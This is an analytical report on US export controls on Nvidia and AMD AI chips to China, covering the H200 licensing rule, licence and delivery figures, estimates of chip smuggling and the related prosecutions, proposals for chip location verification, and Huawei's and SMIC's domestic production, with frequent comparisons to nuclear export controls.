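Nvidia's H20 has slightly more memory than the H100 but is much slower. The H100 can be 3.3 to 6.69 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025). *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours looser chip controls, calls the two chips comparable, which is fair for memory but not for speed. The H20 was also useful for training models, not just running them. Representative John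 Moolenaar, who chairs a House panel on China, cited reports that Tencent had used H20s to train a large model.

Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss when the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China in April 2025. The government reversed itself in July and approved sales in August in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. According to the software company VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call that November, H20 sales for the quarter were about $50 million, which would have made the government's share about $7.5 million.

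### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 is an H100 processor with more and faster memory. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, two generations behind the company's leading chips, but is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

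The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit is just above the MI325X's score of about 20,900, and the bandwidth limit covers the property that Nvidia had preserved in the H20. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit these limits, as it designed the A800 to fit earlier ones.

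The exporter has to certify that the sale meets several conditions:

| Subject | What the exporter certifies |
|---|---|
| Volume | Exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the computing power that US customers have received from the same product |
| American supply | The sale will not delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from US customers |
| Testing | An independent laboratory based in the United States will check the chips' speed, memory and connections before they leave |
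| Buyers | No military, weapons or Entity List user will receive the chips or reach them remotely |
| Remote customers | BIS has a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other countries |
| Trained models | A cloud provider will not pass on weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission |

The 50 percent cap is based on all units sold in the United States since the product's launch, so it rises with each H200 that American customers buy and will not shrink as they move to newer chips. Outsiders cannot calculate the cap because Nvidia does not publish its American H200 sales.

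The promise about foundry capacity is also hard to check. In December 2025 Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock and Chinese orders for more than two million, and had asked TSMC to make more, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, which cites Reuters. Nvidia said the sales would not affect its American customers. But TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on closely related production lines, so extra H200s could take capacity from Blackwell.

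The 25 percent fee does not appear in the BIS rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a parallel tariff increase on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States, pay a 25 percent import duty, have them tested and then ship them to China. The government probably chose this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications.

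Under the same restriction, Chinese companies face stricter licensing for data centres abroad than for those in China. BIS reviews applications to send H200s to Alibaba in Hangzhou case by case, but presumes denial if the chips are going to Alibaba in Singapore, even though it has more trouble inspecting chips in China.

The condition on trained models is the closest that chip controls have come to a nuclear condition of supply. Nuclear suppliers require safeguards on the material a buyer produces with their equipment, and BIS sets a similar condition on what a cloud customer produces with the chip. But IAEA inspectors keep returning after delivery, while the American laboratory examines the chips only before export. After that, BIS relies mostly on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter, although the rule lets it confirm the certificates by "any methods it deems appropriate".

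### How many chips Washington approved

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. In December 2025 two senior Democrats asked it to disclose every H200 approval within 48 hours, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* (2025). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the figures public on 19 November 2026 under a clause of the 2018 act that lets the committee publish licence information if withholding it would harm the national interest.

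Between December 2025 and May 2026 Nvidia and AMD asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, across 21 applications. Freedom Bunker's blog post *Revealed* (2026) gives the exact total, which Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) rounds to 879,000. Some of the remaining applications may still have been under review rather than refused.

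EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down part of the total by buyer. ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Alibaba, the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video company Kuaishou could buy 75,000 each, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. BIS probably capped each buyer at 75,000 chips per supplier, since that figure recurs so often. BIS's remote-access rule limits the computing power that a foreign data centre may give restricted customers without a licence, and Tencent's 75,000 Nvidia H200s alone would provide about a hundred times that limit.

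Critics focused on the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which together account for 272,000 of the approved chips (31 percent), are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The criticism is weaker for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from a partisan conservative site, reports that the Pentagon added them only in June 2026, after these approvals. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so BIS knowingly approved 150,000 chips, or 17 percent, for a listed company. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and does not by itself block a licence.

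### How many arrived

In its May tables, BIS marked the approved sales "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. By then BIS had also approved sales to a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms.

H200 sales to China need approval from both Washington and Beijing, and most of the delay came from Beijing. The Chinese government controls imports and wants its technology companies to buy Chinese processors. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for running finished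 models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Washington had approved by May.

The same report says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The estimate of 600,000, which two unnamed people gave Reuters, is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China under licence in the quarter that ended on 25 October, a figure that includes other Hopper products. At the price of about $27,000 a chip that ServerNews reported, this is at most about 89,000 H200s, while 600,000 would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia may have moved chips to Hong Kong before selling them, other traders may own some of them, or the estimate may be too high. The chips needed American licences to reach Hong Kong in any case, because BIS has treated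 it as part of China since 2020.

In August Nvidia told investors that it was "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China" for the quarter in which these sales brought in $2.4 billion. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. BIS has not withdrawn the January rule, so Nvidia could resume shipments. AMD has said only that it complies with American law.

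The number of licences is therefore a poor measure of the policy's effect. BIS made this point in 2021, when the same committee released data showing 301 licences worth almost $103 billion for suppliers of Huawei and SMIC. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* quotes the bureau's warning that approvals alone do not give "meaningful insight" into what the companies receive. BIS had an interest in playing the figures down, but the H200 records support its point. Counting the 879,868 approvals as deliveries would greatly overstate the computing power China gained in the first half of 2026.

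The licences may also matter less than the weaker chips that Chinese companies can still buy. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. The orders may not all be filled, and Beijing could limit them too, but they are worth more than fourteen times what Nvidia sold China under licence in its best quarter of 2026.

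### Whether sales keep China dependent

The Trump administration argues that selling chips to China prolongs the American lead. President Trump said in December 2025 that H200 sales would cut demand for Chinese chips. Kessler said that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). The argument depends largely on CUDA, the software platform engineers use to write AI programs for Nvidia's processors. Moving those programs to a Huawei chip takes time and money. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, they will keep using CUDA, and Huawei will have fewer customers to pay for its next chip and report its faults. That would delay a Chinese substitute and make the chokepoint last longer.

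ITIF argues that the controls speed up Chinese substitution. It notes that Huawei moved production of its Ascend chips from Taiwan to mainland China after American restrictions and had an improved version by 2022. It would keep the controls on chipmaking tools because it considers tools easier to control than chips. It also argues that American companies need Chinese revenue to pay for research, but Nvidia's results have since weakened that argument. Financial Express (2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion in the October quarter, and only about 2 percent of that came from licensed sales to China.

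But China's drive to make its own chips is older than these controls. According to ITIF, the government set up semiconductor funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. American restrictions gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia, but China would continue the policy even if Nvidia could sell H200s there.

Opponents argue that the sales would give China the computing power that the controls are meant to withhold. The Congressional Research Service reports a concern that looser controls would fill China's gaps in advanced chips. At a hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and expert witnesses all warned that wider access could "supercharge" Beijing's AI and military ambitions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2,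 with support from both parties, for a bill to restrict such exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

Moolenaar has proposed a middle position. He argues that officials should set the limit just above the best chip China can make in quantity, rather than judging exports against the best American chip. American companies could then take customers from Huawei without giving China abilities it lacks. The H200 fails this test because Chinese companies cannot yet match it. Street prices support that judgement, since buyers would not pay so much if a Chinese chip did the job as well. In late October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year before.

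The dependence argument relies on Chinese companies choosing their own chips, but Beijing has restricted their choice. In December 2025, its officials considered requiring companies to buy a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200, and they have since limited imports. By mid-January, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outwitting the American strategy, according to a headline cited in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). If Beijing admits enough H200s to train its best models and reserves the rest of the market for Huawei, China gets much of the benefit of the imports while its own chipmakers keep most of their customers. Officials reportedly described a similar policy to companies in July.

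Supporters of the sales could reply that the large orders for the RTX Pro 5500 show how strongly Chinese engineers still prefer Nvidia, and that Beijing cannot resist its own companies indefinitely. That may be right, but dependence on Nvidia takes years to produce any advantage, whereas an H200 can train models as soon as it is delivered. A government that expects the next few years in AI to be decisive has little reason to accept that trade-off. One that expects a competition lasting decades has more reason to, provided that it can make Chinese companies dependent against their government's wishes. Too few H200s have entered China to settle the question.

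### Nuclear goods in trade bargains

The H200 decision followed trade negotiations between the United States and China, and Republic World describes the licensing arrangement as negotiated by the two governments. Some members of Congress have raised concerns about the president negotiating export controls with China at all. Neither government has published an agreement that trades the H200 for anything, and Nvidia had also lobbied for months before the decision. If the decision was a US concession, the Chinese government has so far made little use of it.

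Nuclear suppliers have also used sensitive goods to bargain, mostly to win contracts. West Germany's 1975 agreement to supply Brazil with up to eight power reactors included enrichment and reprocessing technology that the US government would not let American reactor makers sell. France signed contracts for reprocessing plants with South Korea and Pakistan in the same decade, and dropped both under American pressure. The early NSG guidelines, which urge restraint in selling such plants, were partly a response to deals like these.

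Brazil's case also bears on the dependence argument, because West German supply did not stop the country from developing its own technology. Its navy worked on centrifuges in secret, and in 1987 the government announced that it could enrich uranium without foreign help. The German enrichment process never produced fuel commercially.

More recent nuclear bargains have been political. The United States obtained the 2008 waiver for India as part of a wider partnership, and its 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia could lead to enrichment there. But none of these buyers was a rival whose progress the supplier was trying to slow. Licensing the H200 for China is more like the Nixon administration's decision during détente to let the Soviet Union buy machines for making precision ball bearings, which were controlled under CoCom's rules rather than nuclear ones.

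American law also makes nuclear concessions slower to grant and easier to reverse than chip concessions. Congress reviews agreements such as the Saudi one before they take effect, while BIS changed the H200 policy in a final rule without asking for public comment. Nuclear cooperation agreements with states not recognised as nuclear-weapon states must give the United States the right to demand its equipment and material back if the buyer tests a nuclear explosive. The January rule has no such term for chips, and BIS would have little means of enforcing one in a Chinese data centre.

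## Chip smuggling and the enforcement of US rules

Chinese buyers have also obtained Nvidia's chips without a licence. For years Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of smuggling to China, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. On 3 December 2026, ten days after Nvidia reinstated him, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips. It is unclear how many have reached China and whether the US government can do much about it.

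### Estimates of the quantity

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. The most detailed attempt is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used for AI. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equal in speed to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

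Epoch used two methods to reach this figure. The first adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounts this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all diversion has come to light. Research on tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced that assumption. The assumed range is very wide, and Epoch gives its upper end as 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a footnote. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

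The second estimate starts from the grey market inside China, where selling such chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers in 2024, which it puts at 38 to 150, by the number of chips each one handles in a year, which could be anywhere from a couple of hundred to 12,000. This gives a median estimate of 700,000.

The first route depends heavily on two cases, which together account for 89 percent of its 282,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutions linked to the server maker Super Micro account for about 141,000, and press reports about Megaspeed, the Singapore company, account for another 111,000. According to those reports, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, a gap of more than a third. IAEA inspectors compare recorded and actual stocks of nuclear material in the same way. The gap does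 not prove smuggling, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first row is Epoch's conversion of an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The original estimate, CNAS (2025), counted chips of all speeds and had a median of about 140,000. The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its second route on the CNAS method.

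Customs records provide a separate check on estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, and some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips. Even so, the records suggest that the number of smuggled chips is closer to the hundreds of thousands than to the low thousands that court cases can document individually.

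### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

American prosecutors have brought at least five substantial cases since November 2025.

| Announced | Defendants | Goods that prosecutors named |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Janford Realtor, Tampa, and associates | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped |
| December 2025 | Hao Global, near Houston, and its owner | H100s and H200s worth $160 million, exported or attempted |
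| March 2026 | A co-founder of Super Micro, a sales manager and a contractor | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in South-East Asia |
| March 2026 | Two Americans and a Hong Kong citizen | An order for 750 servers worth about $170 million |
| October 2026 | Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | Servers worth more than $300 million |

The figures come from the Justice Department and two secondary accounts, Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026) and BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. A total would be unreliable because some figures cover attempted exports and others only completed ones. In the Houston case, for example, the plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors specify at least $510 million of servers diverted in a few weeks of 2025, but also say that most of the $2.5 billion eventually went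 to China.

The Super Micro case has gone furthest against people inside the industry. Willy Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, conspiring to smuggle goods, conspiring to defraud the United States, and obstructing justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Wally Liaw, the company's co-founder, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Steven Chang, a sales manager, is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

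Lui, whose case is the newest, faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official who says that Lui sold to the Chinese government itself. Lui has not been convicted. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) explains that the alleged shipments went first to Malaysia and Singapore, and that exports to those countries needed no licence at the time. BIS closed that gap with its November 2026 rule.

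In these and related cases, courts have accepted several guilty pleas, but in one a judge excluded key evidence. Sentences so far have been light compared with the legal maximum. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips. Other governments have begun to act too. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and they allege that 74 of the servers entered China.

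### How BIS finds breaches

BIS relies first on the exporter. A seller must screen its customers against the government's lists, ask what the goods are for and refuse to ship if the answers look wrong. Companies that find a violation of their own can report it in return for a lower penalty. This works best for the first sale. Huang told senators that chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), and Nvidia has no contract with most of those buyers. (BIS's new rule on remote access makes sellers look further down this chain.)

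The second source is information from competitors, employees, banks, journalists and intelligence agencies, which can travel slowly. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, seventeen months later, although American authorities had been investigating for more than two years. Huang said that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating. It is unclear what the government told Nvidia in the meantime, and a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

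BIS also carries out end-use checks, visiting buyers to confirm that they are real and that the goods are where the exporter said they would be. It has only about a dozen export control officers abroad, compared with the IAEA's more than 200 inspectors, and in 2023 one officer covered all of South-East Asia. A visit can also fail. Prosecutors say that in December 2025 Sun lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to see servers that were already in China.

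The bureau is small for the trade it polices. It has about 600 staff, and Congress gave it about $191 million a year in 2024 and 2025, less than the value of the servers in the Lui case alone. In 2025 it lost some of its most experienced people, including Matthew Borman, a career official who had worked on export controls for decades. Press reports that summer described thousands of licence applications waiting for a decision. The FBI and the Pentagon's investigators also work on chip cases, so the bureau's budget understates the government's effort, but neither can easily replace a licensing officer who knows which buyers are suspicious.

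The law allows severe penalties. Conspiring to violate the export rules carries up to 20 years in prison, and the related smuggling and fraud conspiracies carry up to five years each, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of twice the value of the sale without a criminal case. In 2023 it fined Seagate, an American hard drive maker, $300 million for supplying Huawei.

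Such fines should worry a large manufacturer but mean much less to a shell company such as Hao Global, which a US attorney described as having "virtually no assets or resources". Epoch estimates that smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the profits are large. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. The cases since late 2025 are a change from that record, though it is too early to know whether they have deterred anyone.

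### Chips that report their location

If officers cannot visit every data centre, the chips could help to show their own location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require this in some form. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, a week after the Super Micro arrests. It is now in the same defence package as the MATCH Act, and Eastland reports that it changed little in the negotiations. As of 4 December it was not law.

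The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The department could choose regular audits at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, location checks by "ping", or another method.

In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

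maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A server can estimate how far away a chip could be by timing its reply, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away. It could be in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. The chip must sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer could answer for it. The check can show which region a chip is in but not which building, and it does not show who is using the chip remotely.

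Nvidia has publicly responded to such ideas with "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argues that hackers could misuse any hidden function and that foreign customers would come to distrust American chips. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders the chip. This answers the objection about kill switches but leaves open whether buyers will trust a chip that reports to an American server.

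In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether the idea would work, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him chip tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Huang has since told the Senate that Nvidia has deployed its own anti-smuggling technology, Fleet Intelligence, as quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). This makes the claim of infeasibility hard to sustain, and leaves trust and cost as the stronger objections.

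In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor", citing calls in Congress for location tracking. The complaint shows how a tracking rule could help the Chinese government persuade its companies to buy Huawei's processors. It is not good evidence of a flaw in the chip, because Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20. Supporters of tracking argue that if BIS could verify chips' locations, it could approve more exports to places like Malaysia and use its few officers where the checks suggest a problem.

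Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections are only one option and that the bill calls them "periodic", which would let an owner prepare. She contrasts this with nuclear inspections, a little too sharply, since IAEA inspectors announce many of their visits. But they also have seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. A chip audit without anything similar would show only where the chips were on the day of the audit.

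### Why chips are harder to guard than plutonium

Nuclear material is radioactive, leaves traces and is kept in a limited number of plants, where inspectors account for it by the kilogram. Chips are made by the million, have thousands of lawful buyers and emit nothing that distinguishes them from ordinary electronics. An inspector can't tell from an empty rack which chips it held.

Chips have some features that should make enforcement easier. Each has a serial number, one company designs most of them, and a large cluster needs a great deal of electricity. A chip's reply to a ping can also help verify it. Chips lose value quickly, whereas plutonium stays usable in weapons for decades. Delaying a delivery by two years therefore removes much of its value, but sentencing a smuggler in 2027 cannot undo the work the chips did in 2025.

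Chip controls probably differ from nuclear controls more in their institutions than in the physical goods. No international body inspects exported chips. BIS officers can enter a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand only if the owner and the host government cooperate, and no treaty requires them to. A government that buys nuclear goods accepts inspectors, but in the chip trade the final buyer's government is the target of the controls, and its law does not forbid the resale.

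Nuclear controls also worked poorly where there were no inspections. The Khan network lasted about sixteen years, while the Super Micro scheme allegedly began in October 2023 and led to charges in March 2026. American prosecutors were quicker, but the quantities in the alleged scheme were much larger, and Khan's customers needed only one successful programme.

### How much smuggling the controls can bear

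The main reply to the smuggling figures rests on that last difference. A few kilograms of missing plutonium could be enough for a bomb, while a few thousand missing chips change China's position very little. Defenders of the controls can therefore accept that smuggling is extensive and still argue that it leaves China with far fewer chips than it would have bought legally without them.

The estimates give this reply considerable support. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 3 percent of the world's stock of AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, compared with about 20 million worldwide. Demand is higher still, with Chinese orders for more than two million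 H200s in December 2025 exceeding the upper end of Epoch's estimate for everything smuggled by then.

Epoch notes that 660,000 H100-equivalents is about what the American company xAI had at the time, so smuggling on that scale could still supply one or two leading laboratories even while most Chinese companies went without. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the model-training capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 10 percent.

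Controls also cause some smuggling. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China while the United States blocked the H20 between April and July 2025. Some buyers replaced lawful purchases of the H20 with illegal purchases of a more powerful chip. An estimate of what the controls achieve should subtract this substitution, but nobody has measured how much of the smuggling would have happened if the H20 had stayed on sale.

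## China's own chips and tools

Chinese companies don't need export licences or smugglers to get chips they can make themselves, so China's own output is the best evidence of how long the American chokepoints will last. By late 2026, Chinese factories were making hundreds of thousands of AI processors, but they used Dutch machines to print the chips and didn't have enough good memory for them.

### Printing chips without EUV

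Since 2022, SMIC has sold 7-nanometre chips made without an EUV machine. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. On the dozen or so finest layers, a factory with immersion DUV machines has to expose the wafer two to four times where an EUV machine would do it once. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC. They also cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that its yield, the share of chips that work, may be as low as 20 percent.

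SMIC's chips are good enough to sell. Its newest process packs transistors about as tightly as TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process, but is slower and less efficient than modern processes, according to *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026). Epoch AI estimates its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

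Low yields also limit the size of a chip. One defect can ruin a whole chip, so a larger chip is more likely to fail. If defects fall at random:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per unit of area, and A is the chip's area. In Epoch's example, a factory with a 70 percent yield on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would get 12 percent on a chip of 800. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each. At the same defect rate, 18 percent of these pieces would work, compared with 35 percent of the 400-square-millimetre pieces in its successor, the Ascend 950. Huawei could use large pieces in 2025 partly because TSMC had made many of them. Huawei had obtained about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through another company, Sophgo, in breach of American rules. It now depends on SMIC, which probably explains the smaller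 design.

### Huawei against Nvidia

Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the gap in computing power is wider. Huawei's chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. At the extremes of Epoch's ranges most favorable to Huawei, that figure would reach only 6 percent.

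The strongest Ascend chip, the 950DT, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and similar memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic. The gap is narrower per dollar. Epoch assumes prices of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, at which the two chips would offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. This matters because running trained models often depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic speed.

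Huawei also compensates by connecting more chips. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Epoch considers this Huawei's most competitive area, but distant chips in such a large system must share congested links. Huawei has not published figures showing how much this slows the system. Huawei's software, CANN, is also less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so the real gap is probably wider than the specifications suggest.

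Other estimates are broadly similar. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, also gives 1.5 million chips for 2026. It says Nvidia's best chips are about four times as powerful as Huawei's, and cites the research firm Bernstein's estimate that China's AI computing power in 2025 was 14 percent of America's, though that figure may include foreign chips.

Epoch's figure for Huawei is only about a third higher than its estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It also roughly equals the computing power of the chips Washington had licensed for China by May 2026. A change in American licensing policy could therefore add as much to China's supply as a year of Huawei's production.

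In autumn 2025 Jensen Huang said that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* examined that claim with Chris McGuire, the former US official who later criticised the H200 licences. McGuire thinks Huawei is falling further behind. Both he and Epoch expect Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Epoch bases its estimate on Huawei's published plans, in which no Ascend chip before late 2028 comes close to the speed of Nvidia's B200, a late-2024 chip.

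### Memory

Huawei's product range shows how scarce HBM is in China. Epoch divides the 1.5 million chips by the memory they probably use:

| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Probable source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

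On these figures, only 16 percent of Huawei's chips use HBM made in China. Epoch calls its smuggling numbers highly speculative. It also inferred its classification of the 950PR from the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory its own HBM and has not named the manufacturer, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

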